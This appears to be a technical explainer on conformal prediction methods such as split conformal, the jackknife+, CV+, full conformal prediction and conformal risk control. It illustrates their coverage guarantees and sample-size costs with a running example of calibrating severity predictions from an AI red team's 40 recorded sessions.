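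A guarantee about realised coverage can be practically meaningful with a small calibration set, so Kladny and colleagues go too far when they say it requires a very large one. Getting close to the target does take a lot of data. Under the ordinary rule, the coverage guaranteed with 95% confidence rises from 74% with ten calibration images to about 86% with 200. But a user who needs at least 90% coverage, and can tolerate an average well above that, needs only 29 cases to guarantee it with the same confidence. Whether the prediction sets are still narrow enough to be useful depends on the predictor.

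### Coarse thresholds and borrowed scores

Small calibration sets also make the threshold coarse, since it has to be one of the observed scores. With 18 sessions and a 90% target, the rule selects the largest score, and marginal coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 sessions, it selects the second largest, and coverage is exactly 90%. One more session can make every range noticeably narrower. With nine sessions, raising the target from 90% to 91% changes the threshold from finite to infinite.

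*RSA-CP* (Bhagwat, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding N reference scores to the m real ones to fill the gaps. These can come from a simulator, a fitted model, an earlier study or even a random number generator. The method calculates which ranks the real scores could occupy in the combined list and uses those ranks to choose a threshold between the real scores. Because the two kinds of score may be on different scales, one version first shifts and stretches the real scores to match the reference scores, without changing their order.

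Bhagwat and colleagues give two kinds of bound. One can be computed for any choice of reference scores, however poor. The other limits the distance between marginal coverage and its target to

1/(m + N + 1) + ε,

where ε measures how far the distribution of the reference scores is from that of the real ones. If a red team adds 990 scores from automated attacks to its nine human sessions, the first term is only 0.1 percentage points. But if ε is 0.05, coverage could still be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

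On the ImageNet image-classification task, RSA-CP produced smaller prediction sets than split conformal prediction and kept coverage close to the target. In a simulation, coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds even when the reference scores matched poorly. The *RSA-CP* abstract also reports shorter prediction intervals. These gains are significant when the two sets of scores have similar distributions, but a red team has little reason to assume this. Human attackers adapt to a system's replies in ways that automated attacks may not, and the team would need human sessions to measure the difference. The bounds also apply to average coverage across calibration sets, so the borrowed scores do not replace the 29 sessions needed for confidence in a single set.

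### What the other procedures can promise

Vovk's theorem works because the calibration scores are independent of each other once the predictor is fixed. Procedures that refit the predictor lose this independence. In the jackknife+, session 7 helps fit the predictor tested on session 12, and vice versa. The errors are then related, so one unlucky dataset can distort all of them together.

Bian and Barber constructed predictors for which the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction give almost no coverage on about a fraction α of datasets and almost complete coverage on the rest. The average coverage is still 1 − α, so the marginal guarantee holds. For a 90% target, about one dataset in ten would produce ranges that nearly always miss.

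The construction for the jackknife+ uses a predictor that works like a clock. It assigns each case a number of steps based on the case's inputs, adds up the steps for the cases it was fitted on and the case it is predicting, and moves a hand around a dial by that total. The prediction is sensible if the hand stops in a sector that covers about a tenth of the dial, and far too high otherwise. When the procedure leaves out a session and predicts it, the total always includes the same n sessions, so the hand always stops in the same place. In an unlucky dataset, that place is inside the sector, and all the left-out errors are small. A new case changes the total and usually moves the hand out of the sector, so the procedure gives a narrow range in the wrong place.

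No one would use such a predictor, and Bian and Barber call their counterexamples "extremely unrealistic". Their lower bound on the share of disastrous datasets is α − 6√(ln n/n), which is negative for α = 0.1 until n reaches about 38,000, so the theorem does not prove that a team with 40 sessions faces this risk. It does rule out a guarantee like that of split conformal prediction, which holds for all predictors and sample sizes. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) notes that the negative results for the jackknife+ carry over to cross-conformal prediction, a closely related procedure.

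CV+ leaves out groups of sessions, called folds, and the errors within each fold are independent once the predictor for that fold is fixed. This is enough for Bian and Barber to prove a bound without further assumptions. With K folds of m sessions each, the realised miss rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m).

For the other two procedures, Liang and Barber proved in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) that a guarantee returns if the predictor is stable, meaning that its predictions barely change when some of the fitting data changes. Steinberger and Leeb had established a version for the plain jackknife in *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018), which applies as the sample size goes to infinity. Liang and Barber's results hold for finite samples but require slightly wider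 intervals, except that the jackknife+ doesn't need the widening if outcomes vary continuously. Stability has to be assumed or known from the fitting method, because, according to a proof Liang and Barber cite, no assumption-free test can certify it from data with much more power than guessing.

Putting the 40 sessions into these formulas, with α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, gives very different promises:

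| Procedure | Extra assumption | Realised coverage promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split, 20 to fit and 20 to calibrate | None | 78.4% |
| CV+, two folds of 20 | None | 19.3% |
| Jackknife+, slightly widened | Stable predictor | At most 22.1% |
| Full conformal, slightly widened | Stable predictor | At most 22.1% |

The figures in the last two rows hold only under perfect stability, and any instability lowers them. The team would need 1,476 sessions, or 8,856 hours, to guarantee even 70% coverage with CV+ by this formula.

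These low figures come largely from loose formulas. A perfectly stable predictor is in effect fixed, so all three procedures use all 40 sessions for calibration and return the same ranges. The Beta distribution then applies, and the true figure is 81.7%, far above 22.1%. The bounds for the refitting procedures show that a guarantee exists in principle, but a red team cannot use them to choose a sample size.

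A simulation by Bian and Barber gives a better idea of ordinary behaviour. They fitted a linear model to 500 cases with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 input variables, and ran 200 trials at each setting with a 90% target. Realised coverage for split conformal prediction stayed near the target at every setting. The jackknife+ and full conformal prediction also stayed near it, except with 500 variables, where the number of inputs matched the number of cases and small changes in the data produced very different fits. Their coverage at that setting varied widely and was well below 90% in a large fraction of trials, while coverage for CV+ with 20 folds was consistently well above the target.

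A red team could reproduce the bad case by fitting a model that predicts severity from about 40 automated test scores to only 40 sessions. The jackknife+'s lack of a general guarantee is a much smaller worry if the team fits a straight line to a single score, because the model then has far fewer inputs than sessions.

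## Refitting a predictor on recorded results: the jackknife+ comparison

A team with 40 recorded sessions can leave one out by deleting its row from a spreadsheet and refitting the line that predicts severity from the automated test score. This adds no red-team hours to the 240 already spent, so the team can choose a procedure by the width of its prediction ranges and the strength of its guarantee.

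Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the standard comparison for this situation in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. Engineers who fit surrogate models are in much the same position. In *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) advise them to use the jackknife+ or full conformal prediction instead of splitting small datasets.

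### From left-out errors to a range

Let f be the line fitted to all n sessions, and f₋ᵢ the line fitted to all of them except session i. The left-out error of session i is

Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|.

As before, k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, which is 37 for 40 sessions and α = 0.1. Four procedures turn the left-out errors into a range for a new scenario x:

- **Jackknife:** f(x) plus or minus the k-th smallest Rᵢ.
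- **Jackknife+:** from the k-th largest value of f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest value of f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.
- **Jackknife-minmax:** from the lowest f₋ᵢ(x) minus the k-th smallest Rᵢ to the highest f₋ᵢ(x) plus the k-th smallest Rᵢ.
- **CV+:** the same as the jackknife+, except that the team divides the sessions into K equal folds and leaves out the whole fold containing session i.

Suppose the line fitted without session 7 predicts a severity of 30 for that session, and the actual severity was 42, so the left-out error is 12. For the new scenario, the line fitted to all 40 sessions predicts 35, and the line fitted without session 7 predicts 36. The jackknife centers every session's error on the prediction from the full line, 35, so session 7 gives 23 and 47. The jackknife+ centers each error on the prediction from the line fitted without that session, which is 36 for session 7 and gives 24 and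 48. Both procedures compute a pair for each of the 40 sessions, then take the fourth smallest lower value and the 37th smallest upper value.

The jackknife-minmax is more conservative. If the 40 lines' predictions for the new scenario range from 33.5 to 36.5, and the 37th smallest error is 17, its interval is 16.5 to 53.5.

All four avoid the mistake of measuring a line's errors on the sessions used to fit it. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, gives a simple example. Exchangeable numbers stay exchangeable if the average of all n is subtracted from each, but not if the average of only the first n − 1 is subtracted, because the last number had no part in that average. Likewise, a new session had no part in fitting the line, so its error is not exchangeable with the errors of the sessions that did.

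### Four guarantees of different strength

Barber and colleagues give the following guarantees for average coverage, with no assumption about the predictor's quality or stability:

| Procedure | Guaranteed coverage | Typical coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jackknife | None | About 1 − α, less if the predictor is unstable |
| Jackknife+ | 1 − 2α | About 1 − α |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1 − α | Above 1 − α |
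| CV+ | 1 − 2α, less a small term | 1 − α or slightly more |

The small term for CV+ is the lesser of 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1) and (1 − K/n)/(K + 1). It is at most √(2/n), and it is zero when every fold is a single session, in which case CV+ is the same as the jackknife+.

The guarantees require the sessions to be exchangeable and the fitting method to give the same result whatever their order. Ordinary least squares meets the second condition, but a method that gives recent sessions more weight does not. Each refit must also repeat every choice that the team made by looking at the outcomes. If the team picked the best of five automated scores using all 40 sessions, it must pick again each time it leaves one out. Hatstatt and colleagues faced this problem with surrogate models whose terms are selected from the data. Leaving out a data point can change the selection, so they could not use the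 computational shortcuts that work for a fixed set of terms.

The jackknife has no guarantee because a predictor fitted to n sessions can give different predictions from one fitted to n − 1. Barber and colleagues show this with a contrived predictor. In a simplified version of their example, every true severity is 0. The predictor returns 0 for any scenario it was fitted on, and for any other scenario it returns the number of sessions it was fitted on. With 40 sessions, each left-out error is 39 and the prediction for a new scenario is 40, so the jackknife's range is 1 to 79, which excludes the true severity of 0. The jackknife+ centres its range on 39, the prediction from the predictors fitted to 39 sessions, so its range is 0 to 78 and includes the true severity.

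### The tournament behind 1 − 2α

For split conformal prediction, one fixed predictor scores every session, so the ranks of the scores settle the matter. In the jackknife+, a different line produces each left-out error. Barber and colleagues handle this by comparing sessions two at a time, like players in a tournament. With 40 sessions and k = 37, the argument runs as follows:

1. Add the new session to the 40 finished ones, as if its outcome were already known. This makes 41 players.
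2. For each pair of players, fit the line to the other 39 sessions. The player with the larger error under that line wins the game.
3. Call a player strange if it wins at least 37 of its 40 games. A strange player can lose at most three.
4. Suppose there are s strange players. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each game has a loser. Since each of them can lose at most three games, s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 3s, so s is at most 7.
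5. The sessions are exchangeable and the fit ignores their order, so each of the 41 players is equally likely to be strange. The new session is strange with probability at most 7/41, or 17.1%.
6. If the new outcome lies above the jackknife+ range, it exceeds at least 37 of the values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. In the game against session i, the line is exactly f₋ᵢ, so the new session has the larger error in at least 37 games and is strange. The same holds for an outcome below the range.

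The jackknife+ therefore misses at most 17.1% of the time. A tie counts as a win for neither player, which does not weaken the argument. For general n and k, the same steps show that there are at most 2(n − k) + 1 strange players. This is always less than 2α(n + 1), which gives the published guarantee of 1 − 2α.

Keeping the whole-number count instead of rounding it to 2α gives a slightly better guarantee, which is useful with few sessions. For 40 sessions, the possible thresholds are:

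| Threshold | Coverage if the predictor is perfectly stable | Guaranteed coverage for any predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37th smallest (α = 0.1) | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| 38th smallest | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| 39th smallest (α = 0.05) | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Largest | 97.6% | 97.6% |

A team that needs 90% coverage in the worst case must therefore use the 39th smallest value, whether it relies on the published theorem or the finer count.

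The jackknife-minmax guarantees the full 1 − α coverage by making games harder to win. A player wins only if its smallest error across all its games exceeds its opponent's error in the game being played. Among the strange players, the one whose smallest error is lowest cannot beat any of the others. Its 37 required wins must therefore all come against players that are not strange, so at most four of the 41 players can be strange. The chance of a miss is then at most 4/41, or 9.8%.

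### Why the factor of two stays

As many as seven sessions can be strange because wins can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose seven of the 41 sessions are hard to predict and the other 34 are easy. Each hard session beats all 34 easy ones. If each also beats three of the other six hard ones, it has 37 wins, so all seven are strange and the jackknife+ can miss whichever of them is the new session. With a single fixed predictor, the errors would have one order from smallest to largest, so only the four sessions with the largest errors could have 37 or more wins.

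Barber and colleagues construct a predictor that produces such circles with independent data. It predicts easy cases exactly and always predicts too low on hard ones, which make up a fraction just under 2α of the cases. Each case carries a random sign, and the predictor multiplies the signs of all the cases it was fitted on. Leaving out a different case can flip the product, which reverses the order of the errors among the hard cases. Each hard case then has a larger error than about half of the other hard cases, which is enough for the jackknife+ to miss nearly all the hard cases.

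This proves that no general theorem can replace 1 − 2α with 1 − α, but it has little bearing on a red team's line. For α = 0.1, the proof shows coverage below 90% only with more than about 38,000 sessions, the same number as for Bian and Barber's clock-like predictor.

Gasparin and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction*, explain the factor of two differently for methods that leave out folds. Each fold gives a p-value, which measures how unusual a candidate outcome is compared with the errors in that fold. The p-values are dependent because the folds share fitting data, and the average of dependent p-values can be too small by a factor of up to two. The theorem must allow for the worst possible dependence, but real data rarely show it, so coverage usually lies between 1 − α and 1.

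Gasparin and Ramdas use this slack to shrink the sets while keeping the 1 − 2α guarantee. One version averages the p-values of the first fold, the first two folds and so on, and rejects a candidate outcome if any of these averages is α or less. Another compares the overall average with a random cutoff between α and 2α. At α = 0.1, the running-average version always returns the whole scale unless the folds have about ten sessions each, so a team with 40 sessions could use at most four folds. The random cutoff allows smaller folds. With five folds of eight sessions, the lowest possible average is 1/9, or 0.111, and the cutoff is above that about 89% of the time.

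### Stability and what it restores

Barber and colleagues make the idea of a stable predictor precise. They call a predictor (ε, ν) out-of-sample stable if

P(|f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν,

where x is a new scenario. In words, the prediction moves by more than ε with probability at most ν. Under this condition, widening the jackknife's range by ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. For the jackknife+, widening by 2ε gives at least 1 − α − 4√ν. If outcomes vary smoothly enough that few fall within ε of the range's ends, the widening is unnecessary and costs only a little coverage. *Leave a Window Out* (2026), a paper on time series, cites this result as the reason the plain jackknife works on exchangeable data.

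In-sample stability is a stronger requirement. The prediction for session i must stay almost the same when the team leaves out session i. A predictor that returns the severity of the most similar past scenario is reasonably stable out of sample, because leaving out a session affects a new prediction only if that session was the nearest one, which has probability 1/40. But each finished session is its own nearest neighbour, so the predictor has no error on the sessions it was fitted on, and a range based on those errors would have zero width. If a predictor had both kinds of stability, even a naive range based on its in-sample errors would come close to the target coverage.

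The nearest-neighbour example has ε = 0 and ν = 1/40, so the stability formulas guarantee 58% coverage for the jackknife and 27% for the jackknife+. The 27% figure is useless, because the jackknife+ already guarantees 80% without assuming stability. Its stability formula would guarantee more than 80% only with more than 1,600 sessions. Stability explains why both methods usually come close to 90% coverage, but a team with 40 sessions can't use these formulas to guarantee that level.

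All these results concern coverage averaged over datasets, not the coverage achieved on a particular dataset. *PRESCCO* (2026), which compares prediction intervals for patients, reports that the width of the jackknife+ interval is also likely to vary a lot between datasets.

### Experiments on unstable and ordinary predictors

Barber and colleagues designed a simulation to make the predictor unstable. They drew 100 training cases with between 5 and 200 input variables, made the outcome a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They ran 50 trials per setting, each with 100 test cases, and aimed for 90% coverage.

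With 100 cases and far fewer variables, the jackknife and jackknife+ gave nearly identical ranges and about the right coverage. With 100 variables, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%, while the jackknife+ stayed near 90% with only slightly wider ranges. With many more variables than cases, the two methods agreed again. Least squares then has many exact solutions, and the rule of choosing the one with the smallest coefficients is stable.

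The jackknife-minmax covered more than 90% throughout. With 100 or more variables, the naive range had zero width and zero coverage because the model reproduced its training outcomes exactly. Split conformal prediction kept its coverage, but its ranges became very wide near 50 variables because it fitted the model to only half of the cases.

If a red team divided 40 sessions equally, split conformal would become unstable at about 20 automated scores, half the number that makes the jackknife+ unstable. The jackknife+ has good average coverage at its own unstable point, but Bian and Barber measured wide variation in that coverage between datasets.

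The second experiment used ordinary data on crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. From each dataset, Barber and colleagues drew 200 training cases and tested on the rest, repeating this 20 times. As predictors, they fitted ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients), random forests and neural networks. The datasets had between 99 and 280 inputs, which is a lot for 200 training cases.

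Coverage for the jackknife and jackknife+ was extremely close to 90%. Where the predictor was less stable, the jackknife+ had slightly higher coverage and slightly wider ranges. The jackknife-minmax was generally too conservative, and the naive method covered less than 90% in some settings. Ranges were usually narrowest for the jackknife, followed by the jackknife+, ten-fold CV+ and split conformal, but split conformal's ranges were sometimes about as narrow as the jackknife+'s and sometimes much wider.

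These results make the jackknife+ a sensible default when a predictor has many inputs and refitting it takes little compute. They don't show how much a red team would gain from the method when fitting a straight line to 40 sessions, because a line with one input needs far less data to fit.

### The cost table in red-team hours

Barber and colleagues compare the procedures by the number of model fits and the number of predictions from fitted models. In the running example, the number of fits hardly matters. The table below lists the fits and the guarantee from the published theorems for each procedure. The last column estimates how far the range extends on each side of the prediction, assuming severities scatter around a straight line with normal errors and a standard deviation of ten points.

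| Procedure | Fits | Threshold | Guaranteed coverage | Points on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split 20/20, α = 0.1 | 1 | 19th of 20 | 90% | 18.5 |
| Jackknife, α = 0.1 | 41 | 37th of 40 | None | 17.5 |
| Jackknife+, α = 0.1 | 40 | 37th of 40 | 80% | 17.5 |
| Jackknife+, α = 0.05 | 40 | 39th of 40 | 90% | 21 |
| Jackknife-minmax, α = 0.1 | 40 | 37th of 40 | 90% | 18.5 |
| Ten-fold CV+, α = 0.1 | 10 | 37th of 40 | 73% | 17.5 |
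| Ten-fold CV+, α = 0.05 | 10 | 39th of 40 | 83% | 21 |

Every row uses the same 240 hours. Using all 40 sessions for both fitting and calibration narrows the range by only about one point, or 6%, compared with an equal split. If the team requires a worst-case guarantee of 90%, the jackknife+ range becomes wider than the split range. The jackknife-minmax is then the better refitting method. Leaving out one of 40 sessions barely moves a straight line, so taking the lowest and highest predictions adds only about a point.

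The advantage of refitting grows with the number of inputs. If the predictor used ten automated scores instead of one, with the same ten-point scatter, the split range would extend about 27 points on each side and the jackknife+ range about 20. The split range would be wider because a predictor with ten coefficients fitted to only 20 sessions makes large errors on the calibration half, and those errors set the width of the range.

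Ten-fold CV+ is a poor choice here. Leaving out groups saves 30 fits, which together take a fraction of a second, and weakens the guarantee. At α = 0.05, the formula gives guaranteed coverage of 85% for two folds, 75% for five, 83% for ten, 88% for twenty and 90% for forty. With ten folds, it reaches only 88% even at the largest threshold. The whole-number count in the proof gives 90.9% at that threshold, but the range is then the widest that 40 sessions allow. CV+ makes sense when each fit takes hours of computing, as it might for a large neural network.

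For a straight line, even the 40 refits are unnecessary. Ordinary least squares allows the left-out errors to be calculated from a single fit:

Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| / (1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the leverage of session i, a number that is larger for scenarios with unusual automated scores. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) develops approximate versions of the jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax for models without such an exact formula, and needs extra assumptions to limit the effect of the approximation on coverage.

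The jackknife+ also reuses its 40 fits for every later scenario. For 100 new scenarios, it needs 4,000 predictions from those fitted lines, whereas naive full conformal prediction would need 10,100 new fits.

### The fewest sessions for a worst-case 90%

The jackknife+ has a published guarantee of 90% coverage at α = 0.05, and a finite range at that level takes 19 sessions, or 114 hours. The jackknife-minmax keeps the full 1 − α guarantee, so it can reach 90% with α = 0.1 and needs only nine sessions, or 54 hours. Split conformal prediction needs nine sessions for calibration plus those used for fitting, so a team that fits on ten needs 19 in total.

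The tournament count shows that the jackknife+ does not strictly require 19 sessions. With nine sessions and the largest threshold, the range misses only if the new session wins all nine of its games. Only one of the ten players can do that, so the miss rate is at most 10%. The jackknife-minmax has the same guarantee at this size, but its range always contains the jackknife+ range, so the jackknife+ range is never wider. With 19 sessions and the largest threshold, the jackknife+ guarantee is 95%.

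Nine sessions are still too few to fit a line reliably, because each refit uses only eight points and one unusual session can tilt the line.

### From misses to graded harm

All the procedures so far count a severity rating one point above the range the same as one fifty points above it. A red team may care more about how far a rating exceeds the range. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from controlling the chance of a miss to controlling the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the range grows.

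Suppose the team sets an upper limit on severity at f(x) + λ (lambda), where λ is a safety margin. The loss is the number of points by which the session's severity exceeds this limit, or zero if it stays below. The largest possible loss, B, is 100. If the predictor was fixed beforehand, the team picks the smallest margin for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss of calibration session i and α is now the permitted average loss, in points.

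The proof begins with the smallest margin for which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α, which the team could compute only if it knew the new session's outcome. By exchangeability, the new session's expected loss at that margin is also at most α. The actual rule replaces the new session's unknown loss with the maximum, B, so the rule's margin is at least as large and the new session's loss is no greater. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

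To keep the average excess at or below five points, the total excess across 40 calibration sessions can be at most 41 × 5 − 100 = 105 points. After an equal split, the total across the 20 calibration sessions can be at most 21 × 5 − 100 = 5 points, which requires a much larger margin. A two-point target cannot be met with 40 sessions, because 41 × 2 = 82 is less than the 100 points reserved for the unseen session. It requires at least 49 sessions, or 294 hours.

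That allowance matters little with large calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that marks growths in pictures of the gut. They set a target of missing at most 10% of the affected pixels on average, and the measured average was 9.87%. With few cases, the rule can be far too cautious. For losses that vary smoothly with the margin, the average loss is guaranteed to lie between α − 2B/(n + 1) and α. With the five-point target and 40 sessions, that range is 0.1 to 5 points.

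Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, use some of the permitted loss that the original rule leaves unused, without needing more labels. Their method calculates the unused amount for each possible complete sample, then redistributes it among the cases. They tested it on an image classifier that can answer with a broader category when it is unsure, using 50 calibration cases and a 15% target. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average answer shrank from 10.77 possible labels to 8.92, with the same guarantee. This should suit a red team, since the improvement requires more computing time rather than more sessions.

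The loss must never rise as the margin grows. A team that also counted false alarms in its loss would break this condition, because a larger margin reduces missed harm but raises more false alarms. The original rule can then miss its target by almost the maximum loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for such cases, but they weaken as the procedure becomes less stable.

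### Average harm without a split

Cohen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control*, combine risk control with the jackknife-minmax, so that a team can limit average harm without reserving sessions for fitting. In the severity example, the method has three steps:

1. Divide the sessions into K equal folds, and fit a line without each fold in turn.
2. For a given margin λ, compute each session's loss using the line that omitted its fold, and average the losses within each fold. Call these averages L̄₁(λ) to L̄ₖ(λ), where the last subscript stands for the number of folds.
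3. Choose the smallest margin for which the sum of the fold averages plus B, divided by K + 1, is at most α. The limit for a new scenario is the highest of the K lines' predictions plus this margin.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at most α. When each fold is a single session and the loss only counts misses, the method is the jackknife-minmax. If the loss can fall to zero, the proof requires at least B/α − 1 folds, which is 19 for the five-point target.

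The number of folds strongly affects the margin. The method adds a whole imaginary fold with the maximum loss, so larger folds lower the total excess allowed for the left-out sessions. With 40 single-session folds, that total may be 105 points, the same as for a predictor fixed in advance. With 20 folds of two, it may be only ten points. Since refitting a line takes no red-team hours, the team should leave out one session at a time.

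Two simulations compared the method with the split version. In the first, a linear model predicted 30 numbers from 50 inputs, and the loss was the share of the 30 that fell outside their intervals. Over 50 repetitions, both versions kept the average loss within the 10% target. The split version produced larger intervals, especially with the smallest datasets. Cohen and colleagues judged 20 folds a good balance between interval size and computing time.

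In the second simulation, a neural network saw the times of 60 events and predicted the next six. The target allowed an average of one of the six to fall outside its interval. Leaving out one sequence at a time again met the target with smaller intervals than splitting the data. Both tests used artificial data, and the linear model had enough inputs that losing part of its training set made it much less accurate. A line with one input would gain less from the better fit, but its intervals would still be narrower because the allowance for the unseen session is smaller.

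One advantage of the split version is that its average-loss guarantee holds for whichever predictor the fitting half produced. The cross-validated guarantee also averages over the data used for fitting, so it does not apply separately to each fitted predictor. Cohen and colleagues suggest a version based on the jackknife+ could give smaller sets than the minmax construction, but they leave it to future work.

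## Full conformal prediction from 19 labelled examples

Full conformal prediction scores every session, including the new one, with the same fitted line. It therefore keeps the 90% guarantee at α = 0.1 while using all the sessions for both fitting and calibration. In the jackknife+, each left-out error comes from a different line, which is why its worst-case guarantee is only 80%. Since the new session has no outcome yet, full conformal prediction has to try each possible outcome in turn.

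### The algorithm

With 40 sessions and α = 0.1, the steps are:

1. Pick a candidate severity y for the new scenario, and add the scenario to the data as a 41st row with outcome y.
2. Fit the predictor to all 41 rows.
3. Compute every row's score under this fit.
4. Keep y if at most 36 of the 40 recorded sessions have a lower score than the new row, which places the new row among the 37 lowest of the 41.
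5. Repeat for every other candidate. The candidates that remain are the prediction set.

Suppose the predictor is the average severity, and the 40 sessions average 35. Adding a candidate of 76 moves the average to 36, so the new row's score is 40. A session that ended at 12 has a score of 24 instead of 23. The team keeps 76 if at least four of the 40 sessions lie 40 or more points from 36. It then tries 77, which shifts the average and all the scores again.

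### Why the data can serve twice

A team can't normally compare a new session's error with the errors from the sessions used to fit its predictor, because fitting makes those errors too small. The problem grows with the number of inputs. If severities scatter around a straight line with normal errors, a range based on the errors of the 40 fitted sessions contains the next outcome about 89% of the time instead of 90%. With ten automated scores as inputs, coverage drops below 80%.

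With full conformal prediction, the predictor still overfits, but it overfits the new row as much as the others. One of the 101 candidate severities is the severity that the session will actually produce. In the fit that uses this candidate, all 41 rows are real sessions with real outcomes, and the predictor was fitted to all of them. Their scores are exchangeable, so the new one is among the 37 lowest with probability 37/41, or 90.2%, if no scores tie. The procedure keeps the true severity exactly when this happens. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the fits with wrong candidates don't affect the coverage guarantee. Those fits only determine how many wrong severities stay in the set.

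They also prove a kind of converse, that any procedure that ignores the order of the data and guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data is full conformal prediction with some choice of score. A team that wants narrower ranges under the same guarantee should therefore look for a better predictor or score, unless it is willing to treat some sessions differently from others.

The guarantee is still an average over datasets, and the Beta distribution that describes realised coverage for split conformal prediction doesn't apply in general to full conformal prediction. However, in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, Gibbs and Candès (2025) proved that realised coverage converges to the target for a family of penalised linear models that includes ridge regression, when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of cases.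 In that setting, comparing the new case directly with the fitted errors leaves a shortfall in coverage that doesn't vanish with more data.

Unlike Liang and Barber's guarantee for stable predictors, this result doesn't require a wider range. However, it assumes a linear relationship with independent noise, and it applies to large datasets. In simulations the approximation was accurate with 200 cases and 20 inputs, but the red team has only a fifth as many cases.

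### Why order must not matter

The new session is always the last row of the table, so a fitting method that treats the last row differently treats the new session differently. If the method drops the last row, the candidate outcome has no influence on the line, the recorded sessions' errors are too small, and coverage falls short as it does in the direct comparison. A method that gives recent rows more weight fits the line too closely to every candidate, so the new row's score tends to be too low and the range too wide.

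Least squares, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averages all ignore the order of the rows. Training a neural network on randomly shuffled data also satisfies the condition if the shuffling treats the new row like any other.

### Counting the refits

If the team records only whether the safeguards failed, full conformal prediction needs two fits per new scenario instead of 101. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, note that the fitting must be repeated for each new case, because the case itself enters the fit. The jackknife+ reuses the same 40 fits for every new scenario, so full conformal prediction needs fewer fits for up to 19 new scenarios and more fits for more than 20.

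The 41st row is hypothetical, so refitting the small predictor takes no red-team hours. Barber and colleagues say full conformal prediction takes too much computation to be practical outside a few special cases, even on moderately sized datasets. Their warning is fair for large models, but it doesn't apply to fitting a line to 41 points.

Full conformal prediction has a modest benefit in the running example. With severities scattered around a line by ten points, its range extends about 17.5 points on each side and has the full 90% guarantee. This range is as narrow as the jackknife+ range at α = 0.1 and one point narrower on each side than the range from an equal split. Full conformal prediction can also give a finite range from nine sessions in total, because it sets none aside for fitting. It is the best of these procedures for a red team with a simple predictor and recorded results.

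### Shortcuts that avoid the refits

For some predictors, one calculation replaces all the fits. In least squares and ridge regression, every row's error changes linearly with the candidate, so its score has the form

Rᵢ(y) = |aᵢ + bᵢy|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the recorded data and the new scenario's inputs but not on y. The new row's rank can only change where its score crosses another row's. Each session contributes at most two such crossing points, so 40 sessions give at most 80 simple equations to solve.

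With the average-severity predictor, for example, the crossing points for the session that ended at 12 are 12 and about 59.2. For candidate severities between them, the new row's score is no higher than that session's. Each of the other sessions has its own interval, and the team keeps every severity that lies in at least four of the 40 intervals. This gives the exact answer even on a continuous scale, which has infinitely many candidates. Exact shortcuts also exist for nearest-neighbour regression and the lasso, a linear model that sets some coefficients to zero.

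Without a shortcut, users with continuous outcomes usually try a grid of candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this loses the formal guarantee. The actual outcome nearly always falls between two grid points, so the procedure never runs the one fit that the proof depends on. They fix this by rounding the recorded outcomes to the same grid before fitting, while computing scores from the unrounded ones. A red team could round severities to the nearest ten, fit 11 times instead of 101 and keep the guarantee, though the predictor would be slightly less accurate. Whole-number ratings need no rounding, because 101 candidates cover the scale.

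*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) extends the ridge shortcut to neural networks. The method trains the network once and estimates how its parameters would shift if the new case joined the data. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained state, which makes the errors linear in y again. On standard benchmarks, the resulting intervals were often tighter than split conformal intervals and had the intended coverage in most cases. However, because the refit is approximate, the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds.

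### A transformer in place of a refit

In-context learning avoids retraining in a different way. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can take a few labelled examples in its input and predict the label of a new case without changing its parameters. A developer first has to train it on many small tasks. After that, swapping the examples has the effect of a refit but takes only another pass through the network.

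Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, designed a transformer for full conformal prediction and tested it with 19 labelled examples per task. For each candidate label, the network receives the 19 examples plus the new case with that label attached, and returns label probabilities for all 20 cases. Each case's score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its recorded or candidate label, so a confident mistake scores high. At a 90% target, the procedure keeps the candidate label if the new case's score is among the 18 lowest of the 20.

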